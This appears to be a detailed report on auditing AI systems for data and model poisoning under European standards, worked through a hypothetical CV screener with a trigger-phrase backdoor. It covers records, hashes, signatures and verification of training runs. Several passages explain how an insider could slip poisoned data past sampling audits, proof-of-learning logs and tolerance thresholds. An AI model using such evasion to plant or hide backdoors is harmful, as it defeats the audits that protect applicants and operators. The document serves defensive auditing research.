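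It is uncertain whether the test must cover poisoning. The guide advises developers to base the test's scope on their threat model, but it only recommends that the threat model cover poisoning, so a developer can leave poisoning out of both. The guide's general description of a security assessment does include data integrity and adversarial attacks. In its worked scenarios, however, the fraud-detection company tests against evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to fool a finished model. The language model provider tests for jailbreaking, bias, memorised data and several other problems, but neither organisation tests for poisoning.

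The guide suggests scanning downloaded models for "serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when somebody opens the file. A scanner can find that code, but it doesn't test for backdoors, which are behaviour stored in the model's parameters.

Independent testers with relevant skills would be more likely to notice the gap. Using them is a "should" (5.2.5-2.1).

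#### Logs

Operators must keep logs, but analysing them for signs of poisoning is optional. An employer could still conform if it stored years of the screener's decisions and never opened the files.

Analysis would be of limited help anyway. The guide's example is an alert that goes off when a fraud model flags an unusually high number of transactions. Suppose the employer sets a similar alert on the screener, which receives 10,000 CVs a month and normally shortlists 10% of them. The expected number shortlisted is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so an alert set three standard deviations above the expected number would go off at 1,090. Five applicants who use the trigger phrase would add at most five. The alert could catch an attacker who sold the phrase to a hundred people, or clumsy poisoning that changed the shortlist as a whole, but it has almost no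 chance of catching an attacker who keeps the phrase secret.

#### How a compromised screener could pass

Suppose the backdoor is already in the screener, and the developer is honest but has never thought about poisoning. Its threat model covers stolen passwords and applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. A script has removed duplicates and offensive text from the training data. A short risk assessment of the downloaded model covers bias and malicious code in the file. The developer has reproduced the publisher's benchmark scores, hired people to attack the upload page, released hashes of the finished model, and written its paragraph about profile sites. The employer keeps logs.

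The developer has a defensible answer to every binding provision in the table except 5.1.2-2, though an auditor could criticise the details. For 5.1.2-2, the result depends on whether the auditor stresses "designed" or "ensure". An auditor who wants to challenge the developer on this provision should start from the standard's definitions, because they make data poisoning an adversarial attack whether or not the developer's threat model includes it.

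### What prEN 18282 promises

The draft standard for the AI Act is more ambitious than EN 304 223 because it promises "objective criteria". But these criteria are meant to show whether a solution "adequately achieves" its goal, and NASA's checklist lists "adequate" as an unverifiable word.

The contents list gives some idea of where to look, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition, has the same structure for the relevant clauses. Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning and clause 10.2 covers model poisoning. Each divides its measures into five kinds, following the verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

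The draft defines "detect" as a measure "intended to identify" threats or attacks, and "control" as one "intended to limit, contain, or manage" their consequences. Under these definitions, a scan that missed every planted document in the screener's data would still be a detection measure because it was intended to find them. The headings by themselves therefore describe process requirements. Clause 10 would contain a property requirement only where its text also requires a result.

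Clause 11 is more promising. It includes "Poisoning resistance testing" (11.4), which has no equivalent in EN 304 223, and "Acceptance criteria" (11.9). A developer required to test resistance and meet a stated criterion would have to produce evidence about the model itself.

But both clauses are less than a page long. Adversarial testing, in clause 11.5, has four subclauses, including one on what the attacker knows, while poisoning resistance testing has none. Less than a page of acceptance criteria could include a rule for setting thresholds, but it could hardly list thresholds that suit a CV screener, a medical scanner and a credit model under several kinds of attack, so it matters who sets them. If clause 11.9 leaves the threshold to the provider, two auditors could agree that the screener met it and still disagree about whether it was strict enough.

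Principle 3 is one of two principles in the introduction that affect everything after them. It lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible for the screener's developer, who cannot inspect the web text that the downloaded language model was trained on and might search the finished model for backdoors instead. But a developer could also invoke the principle just because a test is expensive. Once a provider invokes it, the auditor has to assess a written argument instead of a test result, and two auditors could easily disagree about what is reasonably attainable for a company of ten people.

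Principle 4 rules out any guarantee against all possible attacks and aims for proportionate, evidence-based mitigation "in line with the state of the art". That accurately describes what a standard can deliver, but it is in tension with the presumption of conformity, which would rest on a document whose drafters decline to guarantee resilience.

### Whether the audit guidance tests the model or the paperwork

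An auditor who finds a provision of EN 304 223 unclear would normally turn to the guidance on assessing it, which should be ETSI TS 104 216. The standard's introduction describes that document as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, after the standard's adoption, Wired-Gov described this conformity assessment as still in development. Anyone auditing against the standard should check whether ETSI has since published TS 104 216, because the existing guide can help with writing a test plan but expressly leaves out how to verify conformity with each provision.

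The guide still shows some of what the drafters changed, because it quotes the 2025 technical specification that became EN 304 223. The specification required "appropriate controls" on programming interfaces, where the standard requires "controls". The specification also recommended monitoring a model's internal states where developers "feel" it could help, and the standard drops the word "feel". These edits remove words that make requirements hard to verify, but they don't add a measurement, so an auditor still has to decide how much control is enough.

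ETSI's planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, probably won't help with poisoning either. It is meant to give "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, but its announced topics are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

AESIA's guide to the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements is closer to what the screener's developer needs, because it concerns Article 15 directly. It is a non-binding stopgap until harmonised standards arrive. The method is to identify the system's assets and the people involved with them, find the vulnerabilities, apply security controls, and periodically review whether the controls are effective. The guide then lists generic self-assessment questions. AESIA wants providers to be able to show how they got from the identified risks to the controls they applied. For poisoning, a provider could show all of that with documents.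 Only the periodic review could produce evidence about the model, and only if somebody measures effectiveness by attacking the model.

NIST distinguishes evidence that assessors get by examining documents and other objects, by interviewing staff, and by testing. For the screener's data scan, an assessor could examine the log, ask the engineer what happened to batches that looked odd, and slip twenty marked documents into the incoming data to see how many the scan catches. The test would provide much stronger evidence than the log or the interview, because the log of a useless scan looks the same as the log of a good one.

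Even so, a "test" in an audit report is not always a test of the model. Checking that an outsider can't write to the training folder is a valuable test, but it doesn't show whether the screener would resist documents that arrive through the web. The same ambiguity applies to any audit based on NIST's draft AI overlays or ISO/IEC 27090. Under ISO/IEC 27090, an auditor can test only against the recommendations the supplier chose.

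Some of the checking could be automated. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for continuous conformity assessment, on the grounds that occasional audits are no longer enough for systems that retrain and change. This would suit the screener, since software could confirm at each weekly retraining that every new file has a source and a hash and that the scan ran. Software could also check resistance to poisoning, but only if somebody had first decided what to measure and what result to accept. Until then, automation will mostly check the developer's records more often.

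### Why standards writers prefer processes

Standards writers have good reasons to specify activities, so weak drafting is not the whole explanation. The strongest reason is that nobody can promise the property in full. EN 304 223 warns that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls, and Principle 4 of the European draft gives a similar warning. If a standard required that the screener contain no backdoor, an honest developer could never declare conformity and would lose the market to developers who were less careful about what they signed.

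Circumstances also vary too much for a single number. According to CEN-CENELEC, how well security measures work depends on the data, the model, and the system's scale and operating environment. An attacker who can plant 500 documents controls 0.05% of the screener's training data, but would control half the data of a company with 1,000 examples. A threshold set in documents would therefore be trivial for the screener to meet and impossible for the company. A percentage threshold doesn't suit very large collections, because even a tiny share of one is more text than an attacker needs.

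iTeh Standards' *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* describes the main challenge as the "test oracle problem", in which testers struggle to determine what result to expect, and so whether a test has passed. This makes the screener's ordinary accuracy hard to test, since two recruiters may disagree about the same CV. It matters less for backdoors, where the difficulty is finding the phrase that triggers them. A tester can submit a CV with and without a given phrase and see whether the decision changes, without knowing which decision was right.

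Process requirements also stay useful for longer. Attack methods change every year, and a standard takes several years to write. A requirement to analyse the threats to a system will still make sense after somebody invents a new attack, while a list of approved tests may not. Developers can optimise for a fixed public test, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test, and attackers can learn from it what they have to get past. Process requirements are also easier for small companies to meet. ETSI's guide lets a small team keep its risk assessment on a wiki page, whereas few such teams could afford to retrain a model dozens of times to measure its resistance to attack.

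I find these reasons convincing against a universal guarantee or a universal threshold.

These arguments are much weaker as a defence of requirements that involve no measurement at all. A standard could let the provider set the threshold but still require it to state which attacker it had in mind and what happened when someone tried the attack. This would still be a process requirement, but meeting it would produce evidence about the model.

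EN 304 223 already takes a modest step in this direction. Under 5.1.3-2, developers must tell operators about threats they have identified but cannot resolve, and operators must pass the information on to users. In an honest notice, the screener's developer would tell the employer that it cannot rule out a backdoor inherited from the downloaded language model. An auditor can check for such a notice in minutes. If there is none, the auditor should ask the developer how it resolved the threat, or whether it identified the threat at all.

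## Checking the origin and integrity of data and downloaded models

Two auditors usually agree on whether a developer meets a record requirement because the check is mechanical. For training data and downloaded models, the auditor first lists everything that went into the model, then recomputes the hash of each file, checks the signatures, traces items to a source and a date, and tests whether the developer could have written the records afterwards. The list comes first because the auditor can't hash a file that is missing from it.

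### Listing what went into the model

Software companies already keep lists of the components in their software, called software bills of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes this list as a "nested inventory" because each component can contain others. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models and datasets.

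The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published "minimum elements" for these bills in May 2026. For each model, the elements include the producer, the version, a hash and the earlier model it descends from. For each dataset, they include a hash and the provenance, which covers the data's sources and how it was collected, filtered and labelled. The bill also carries its author's signature and a timestamp.

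Despite their name, the minimum elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, therefore doubt that they can serve as a baseline, and find no other broadly accepted minimum. The AI Act requires providers to document where their data came from, but not in an AIBOM. An auditor who receives an AIBOM therefore has to check which fields the developer filled in. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, give a sample AIBOM for a model that predicts cancer risk. It has a hash for the model file but identifies the training data only by name, version and reference number. An auditor could use it to confirm that a model is the recorded one, but not which patient records were used to train it.

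The screener's bill of materials should list at least the downloaded language model with its configuration files, the million documents, the labels, the training code with its third-party libraries, and the CVs held back for testing. To find omissions, the auditor can compare the bill with evidence the developer created for other reasons, such as the file paths in the training script and the invoices from the labelling contractor. If the script opens a folder of extra profiles that isn't listed, the bill is incomplete.

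Labels are easy to overlook when hashing a dataset. In *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, the hash of an image covers its pixels, while the label is stored beside it. If the screener's developer hashed only the text of each CV, someone could change a thousand labels from "reject" to "shortlist" and every hash would still match.

### Recomputing the hashes

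A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and its length is the same however long the file is. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in one CV gives a completely different hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the chance that two given files have the same one by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a match on purpose.

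*Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that runs this check before a program opens a model file. The tool compares the file's size with the recorded size, then reads the file about a megabyte at a time to compute its SHA-256 hash and compares that with the record. Hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). If the screener's language model takes up 15 GB and its documents, averaging 5 KB each, take up another 5 GB, the developer has only 20 GB to hash. The time required is therefore not a reasonable excuse for skipping the check, and the developer can repeat it before every training run. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking regularly because insiders can tamper with stored files, as an intern did with models at ByteDance.

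A single hash for the whole dataset makes legitimate deletions hard to audit. If the screener's developer deletes a CV at an applicant's request, the hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't distinguish the deletion from tampering. With one hash per document, the auditor can see that exactly one entry is missing and ask to see the applicant's request.

The developer can combine the separate hashes in a Merkle tree. A program hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one "root" hash remains. A million documents need 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To show that a CV was in the set, the developer supplies the CV and 20 other hashes (640 bytes), and the auditor recomputes the hashes up to the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other 999,999 documents, which helps when they contain personal data.

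A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the reference hash, but the file may already have been harmful then. This proof also depends on where the reference came from. If a download page displays both a model and its hash, an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. The auditor should get the reference from somewhere else, such as a signed release note or a record the developer made when it first downloaded the file.

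### Checking the signatures

Unlike a hash, a digital signature can show who produced it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file's hash and was made with the private key.

Some "authenticated" records work differently. *Modelstamp* offers an option that uses one shared secret key both to create the authentication code and to check it. This can work inside a company, but it is weak evidence for outsiders because anyone who can check the record can also forge it.

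A valid signature is also not enough if it belongs to the wrong person. An attacker can alter a popular model, upload it under a similar name and sign it with their own key. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand whose signature to expect. Sigstore, a free signing system, makes this easier by tying signatures to login identities and recording them in a public log. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a check in which the operator specifies the expected signer, and software verifies the signature after download and before the model starts. It also includes a "warn" mode that reports a failure but starts the model anyway, which the paper says must not count as a security control. An auditor should check which mode is on.

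The signature may also cover only some of the model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign files such as the parameters but not the configuration files or the templates that wrap text around each input. Someone who edited an unsigned template could change what the screener reads without changing any parameters. The auditor should compare the list of signed files with the list of files the system loads.

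### Tracing documents to a source and a date

Hashes and signatures don't show where a document came from, so the auditor has to compare the developer's records with outside sources. For the screener, the auditor could draw 300 documents at random, look up the recorded address and collection time of each, and compare the text with the live page or an archived copy. If 1% of the records are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them in the sample is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

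This sample tests the quality of the records but is a poor way to look for poisoned documents. If an attacker planted 500 documents, a sample of 300 would have only a 14% chance of including any of them, and the records for those it included would probably be correct anyway.

Tracing is more useful for datasets that circulate as lists of web addresses, because an attacker can change a page after the publisher compiles the list and before a developer downloads the content. According to Gan and Ghodsi, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that expired domains make this possible. The list would remain unaltered, so hashing and signing only the list would protect the addresses but not the training data.

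Suppose 300,000 of the screener's documents came from a public list of profile pages compiled in 2023, and the developer downloaded them in spring 2026. Software can look up when each domain's current registration began. If a domain's registration began in 2025, someone else may have owned it when the publisher compiled the list, so the auditor should examine documents from that domain first. This search misses domains that changed hands without expiring, and profile-site accounts that someone else took over.

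If the publisher had included a hash of each page, the developer could have detected every change. But web pages often change for innocent reasons, such as a new job title. If 60,000 of the 300,000 pages no longer matched, discarding them would remove a fifth of this material, while accepting them all could let in an attacker's changes. A sensible compromise is to put the changed pages through the same checks as newly collected data. Hashes also wouldn't help if the attacker's page was already there in 2023.

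### Testing whether the records could have been written afterwards

A developer preparing for an audit in December 2027 could write an inventory, date it spring 2026, hash whatever files it still has, and sign the result. The hashes would match and the signature would be valid. The timestamp in the G7 elements doesn't prevent this, because whoever writes the inventory fills it in.

Some backdated records contain contradictions. The G7 elements include the name and version of the tool that generated the bill, so an auditor can check whether that version existed on the stated date. Outsiders may also hold dated copies. For instance, the contractor who labelled the screener's documents may still have the batches it received, and the auditor can hash a few of them for comparison.

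A public append-only log provides stronger evidence. An outside organisation runs the log and publishes summary hashes that each depend on all earlier entries, so the organisation can't alter an old entry undetected. On the day of training, the screener's developer would submit the root hash of its million documents. This hash is 32 bytes long and reveals no applicant's data. The auditor would later recompute the root hash from the stored documents and look for it in the log.

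The entry proves that the dataset existed by that day, but not that the developer collected the documents when it claims or trained on them. A developer could also log two versions of its dataset and show the auditor the better one, so the auditor should ask for every entry made under the developer's identity.

### Records made by the training platform

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having the training platform, rather than the developer, produce the record. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface, and cannot run their own code on the training machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, and hashes the inputs and outputs. It puts those hashes in a signed file that follows in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps in making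 software. It then generates and signs an AIBOM that refers to this file. To check a dataset later, an auditor uploads it with the in-toto file, and the platform compares the hashes.

If the screener's developer had used such a platform, an auditor could confirm that the million documents in storage were the ones submitted for training. The auditor would have to trust the platform, since anyone who stole its signing key could forge records. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass, because the platform doesn't check the data's quality or the intent behind it. The prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for tables and images, so the screener's developer could not use it to fine-tune a language model.

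An in-toto attestation has a subject, which contains the name and hash of a file, and a claim about that file. For the screener, the claim might be that the model was trained on a dataset with a given root hash, using a given version of the training code. The signature covers both parts, so it no longer verifies if somebody edits the claim. If somebody attaches the attestation to a different model, that model's hash won't match the one in the subject.

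*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that uses such attestations to allow, quarantine or block each file before it enters training or deployment. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and lists the missing evidence, whereas many teams would carry on without it. But a publisher can sign a false statement about its training data, and the attestation will still be valid.

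*Atlas* (2025) reduces the need to trust whoever operates the training machines. It runs training inside secure hardware that isolates the computation and signs a description of the software it ran. Each attestation also includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so an auditor can follow the chain from the finished model back to the data. An append-only log stores the results. (Proving that a run followed its declared steps without such a platform or hardware takes other methods.)

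| Prototype | What the researchers tested | Overhead | Tampering caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | TensorFlow training runs of 13 to 231 seconds on one PC | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run | Reported to detect changes to all recorded files, but not poison already in the data |
| *Atlas* | Two language-processing models, BERT and BGE reranker | Under 8% of training time in preliminary tests | A security argument, with no detection figures |
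| Sentry (Gan and Ghodsi) | Five models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, one image dataset and one text dataset | 13% of data-processing time for images and 5% for text, in small batches | The tests measured speed, not detection |
| AIBOM toolkit (Radanliev and colleagues) | 25 AIBOM files and 17 data-science workflows | Typically 47 milliseconds per format check | All format errors, such as missing hashes, with no test of poisoning |
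| Admission gate (Tan and colleagues) | Nothing yet, though they plan tests that include backdoored models | Not measured | Not measured |

The reported overhead seems too low to justify not keeping such records, at least for small models. The detection results are less useful to an auditor, because detecting a changed file is easy once a system has a correct reference hash, and none of these prototypes was shown to recognise poison that was present from the start.

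### What a buyer can find out about a downloaded model

The screener's developer can inspect its own million documents. It has only the finished file for the language model it downloaded, so the same steps establish much less. If the hash matches and the signature belongs to the expected publisher, the developer knows which model it has and that nobody altered it after signing. This rules out a tampered copy on a download site and a lookalike upload, but not poisoned web pages in the publisher's training data or a dishonest publisher.

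Even a signed list of the publisher's training data would not fully prove what the model was trained on. Spoczynski and Melara report that current methods have no efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Hardware-based records like those of *Atlas* could help with future models, but only if the publisher creates them during training, because a buyer can't create them afterwards.

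A model's identity becomes uncertain when someone has converted it. Many people download quantized models, which take up less space because they store each parameter with fewer bits. Often a third party converts them, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file. The converter can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as validly.

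The best check is to repeat the conversion from the original model and see whether the result is identical, byte for byte. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to do this from the record alone. The main gap was the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can change the resulting bytes. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing detail and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor, but only five of eight on another. A mismatch can therefore occur without tampering. A match shows that the conversion was faithful, but not that the original model was free of poisoning.

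If the screener's developer started from a quantized copy, the auditor should ask why the developer didn't use the signed original. Starting again from the original would usually be simpler than reconstructing an undocumented conversion.

The developer can also ask the publisher which web collections it used and when it downloaded them, whether it checked the pages against hashes, how it filtered them, who could change the data or the training code, and whether anyone has reported a backdoor in this version. The developer can secure a right to the answers in the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act calls for. Specific answers with supporting records deserve more weight than a general assurance, but the developer usually has to take them on trust. If the publisher of a free model doesn't reply, the developer can search that model for backdoors or choose a better-documented one.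 A search can find some backdoors but can't prove that there are none.

After this work, an auditor could reasonably write that the screener's developer used version 2.1 of a named publisher's model, that the file was identical to the signed release, and that the publisher described its data sources but provided no evidence for outsiders to check. These findings would not establish that the model was free of poison. Recording the exact version is still useful because, if the publisher later announces that version 2.1 contained a backdoor, the developer can tell the same day which customers have a screener built on it.

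## Checking that the declared training run took place

A developer can store a million documents with valid hashes and signatures and still have trained the screener on something else. File records don't show whether the declared code produced this model from the declared data alone. An employer might ask this about the developer, and the developer might ask it about a contractor that runs the training machines or about its own staff, since one engineer could add an extra folder to the training data overnight.

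There are several ways to check, and they differ in what the auditor has to hold and whom it has to trust.

| Method | What the auditor must hold | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running all or part of the training | The documents, code, starting model and checkpoints for the part it repeats, and similar chips | Its own re-run and, if it samples, the luck of the draw |
| Re-running by a program on the developer's machines | The program's signed records, the starting state and the finished model | That the developer can't forge the program's output |
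| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof, a public description of the procedure, and fingerprints of the data and model | Standard cryptography and the proof software |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The chip's signed report, the maker's public key and the expected hash of the software | The chip's maker and the chip's design |

### Repeating the run

The obvious check is to train the model again and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a cryptographic version. The developer builds a hash tree of the training documents, the order in which they were used, the starting parameters, and the training procedure with its random seeds, then signs the root. The auditor checks the signature and the hashes, then repeats the training. If training is deterministic,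 the auditor must get exactly the same model.

An auditor could afford to do this for the screener. At two bytes per parameter, a 15 GB language model has 7.5 billion parameters, and a million documents of 5 KB come to about 1.25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the whole run takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. An A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would need about 125 hours at 40% of its top speed, and renting one for that long would cost a few hundred dollars. Access may be harder to get than computing time. Under the AI Act, for instance, a notified body can see a model's parameters only as a last resort.

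Repeating a training run to check it is less practical for the largest models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined.

### Re-running a sample

Berghoff's less compute-intensive version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that the developer saves at intervals during training. The auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the documents listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor must choose the segments after the developer has signed the root, because a dishonest developer who knew the choice beforehand would falsify other segments.

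Suppose the screener's developer divides the run into 1,000 segments of 1,000 documents each, and one segment is false. An auditor who re-runs v different segments, chosen at random, finds it with probability v/1,000. Ten re-runs give a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 950. More widespread cheating is much easier to find. With ten false segments, about 260 re-runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and with a hundred, about 30 are enough. If a of M segments are false and the auditor checks v, the cheating goes undetected with a probability of roughly e^(−av/M). In one of Berghoff's examples, 5 of 2,500 segments are false, the auditor checks 50, and the cheating goes undetected about 90% of the time.

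The number of false segments depends on how the insider distributes the poisoned documents. Spreading 500 undeclared documents over 500 segments would falsify half the run, and five re-runs would have a 97% chance of hitting at least one of those segments. If the insider put all 500 in one segment, the auditor would again need 950 re-runs.

More seriously, Berghoff also notes that a segment's record might list an ordinary number of training steps when the segment contained many more, all on poisoned data. The auditor can detect this only by re-running that segment. Sampling more heavily where the parameters changed most would help, but a cheat could alter neighbouring checkpoints to even out the changes.

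Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced a similar log, called "proof of learning", in 2021 to settle disputes about who owns a model. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the log holds the parameters at each checkpoint, the index numbers of the data used to reach that checkpoint, and extra information such as the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that calculates how much to change each parameter. The paper also warns that a developer might start with parameters it had already trained on private data. The screener's training starts from a published file, so an auditor can rule this out by checking the file's hash.

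Later researchers showed how to forge proof-of-learning logs that pass the check and take less computation to produce than honest training, according to *SciCheck* (2026). Even the original goal of proof of learning was too modest for poisoning, because it covered only cheats who use less computation than an honest developer would, and someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more.

### Proof of training data

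Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call "proof of training data". To meet it, an auditor must be able to catch a false account of the data however much computing power the cheat can realistically obtain. They don't claim to have reached this goal, and they describe their tests as heuristics.

One test stops a developer from training a model first and inventing a dataset to match it afterwards. The developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a short number it chooses to produce a random seed. The seed fixes the order in which the documents are used in training and, for a model trained from scratch, the starting parameters. Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different order, so it is extremely hard to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

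Another test relies on the fact that, for a while after training on a document, a language model predicts it better than it predicts similar documents it hasn't seen. The auditor can measure this at each checkpoint, using a sample of the documents listed for the segment and some held-back ones. If the model predicts the listed documents no better than the held-back ones, training probably skipped them. On GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the test could distinguish segments trained on all the listed data from ones that had left out as little as 5% of it. Choi and colleagues also saw the effect in models of up to 1 billion parameters. With a 1% sample of the data, their new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any re-runs.

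The memorisation test can't find added documents, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for, but re-running the training can. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a segment of ordinary web text, the re-run ended measurably far from the reported checkpoint. They acknowledge, however, that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and they list inserted backdoors among the attacks their method does not catch. For comparison, the 500 documents in the screener's threat model are 0.05% of its data.

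*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to another gap in the protocol, which doesn't apply to online or reinforcement learning because nobody knows all the data before training starts. Weekly retraining on recruiters' clicks could still qualify, since each week's clicks are complete before that week's training begins. The developer can compute a new seed from them, provided there are enough clicks to make the order hard to guess.

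### When honest runs don't match

Two honest runs of the same code on the same data can give different parameters, which is a practical problem for all these re-runs. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel don't always use the same order, and different chip models or software versions may use different methods. The small differences carry over into every later training step.

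An auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the re-run and the recorded checkpoint by the distance the parameters moved during the segment:

gap = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the recorded checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the checkpoint the re-run produced. Suppose honest re-runs of a screener segment typically differ by 2%, so the auditor accepts differences of up to 3%. An undeclared document that shifts the result by 1% could then pass unnoticed. An insider who spreads 500 documents over 500 segments is therefore no longer making a mistake. Five re-runs would almost certainly include a false segment, but the auditor might not recognise it as false.

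Restarting from each recorded checkpoint keeps differences between the original run and the replay from building up over the whole run, but it would be better to remove them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work that makes training deterministic enough to replay. If that succeeds, any mismatch is evidence against the declared run. Otherwise, the developer should record the chip model and software versions before training, and the auditor should set the tolerance by re-running a few segments several times on its own hardware. The auditor may be unable to do these re-runs if the original run used expensive or proprietary chips.

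### Re-running during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) moved the re-running into the training run. After every update, their system records a hash of the data, a hash of the optimizer's state and a compact fingerprint of the parameters, and adds them to a signed chain. It also immediately repeats a random 1% of updates, using the same compiled program on the developer's own chips. The auditor later checks the chain and compares the finished model with its fingerprint, without repeating any training.

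The tested models had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest, on two chips, took at most 19% longer to train and used at most 11% more memory. An investigator could also use the chain to check whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help if they learned years later that someone had planted a certain page.

The weak point is that the developer controls the machines. Liu and Sharma rely on an obfuscated program to do the signing, and assume that the developer can't alter it, imitate it or extract its code. Attackers have broken many programs of this kind. Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes a stronger, slower form of attestation instead.

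Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared text in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread their attacks evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being re-run and 500 undeclared documents are placed in 500 separate updates, the probability of re-running at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the same documents are packed into 20 updates, the probability falls to 18%. Checking 10% of updates would raise it to 88% but require ten times as many re-runs.

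### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For training, the statement is that the declared procedure, applied to data with a given fingerprint, produces a model with a given fingerprint. The developer can keep the training data and the parameters private, but not the procedure, because the proof encodes it, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning.

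The developer first rewrites the training arithmetic in whole numbers modulo a large prime, then commits to the data, parameters and intermediate results. A commitment is a short fingerprint that the developer can't change afterwards but can "open" at any position the auditor chooses.

Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. In each round of the "sumcheck" protocol, which checks such sums, the auditor sends a random number and the developer answers with a short formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false answer passes a round only if the random number is one of a few values out of about 2²⁵⁴. For functions that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The developer does this for the model's answers, the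 corrections computed from its errors, and the resulting change in the parameters.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker, but the software must be correct. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) altered a model's parameters and found that a public version of one prover still accepted the proofs, because the software never tied the parameters' values to the claim. That prover was built for running models rather than training them, but an auditor should test any such tool with a few deliberately false claims before relying on it.

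The obstacle is cost.

| Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10 million parameters (Kaizen, 2024) | One full training iteration | 882 seconds |
| Language model, 7 billion | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds |
| Language model, 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds |
| Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion (Liang and colleagues) | Most of one evaluation of the finished model, and no training | 41 to 59 seconds |

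The two fine-tuning figures are measurements by Xia and colleagues from November 2026. They used the system from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was built for low-rank adaptation. This form of fine-tuning freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, which makes the proof much easier than one for full training.

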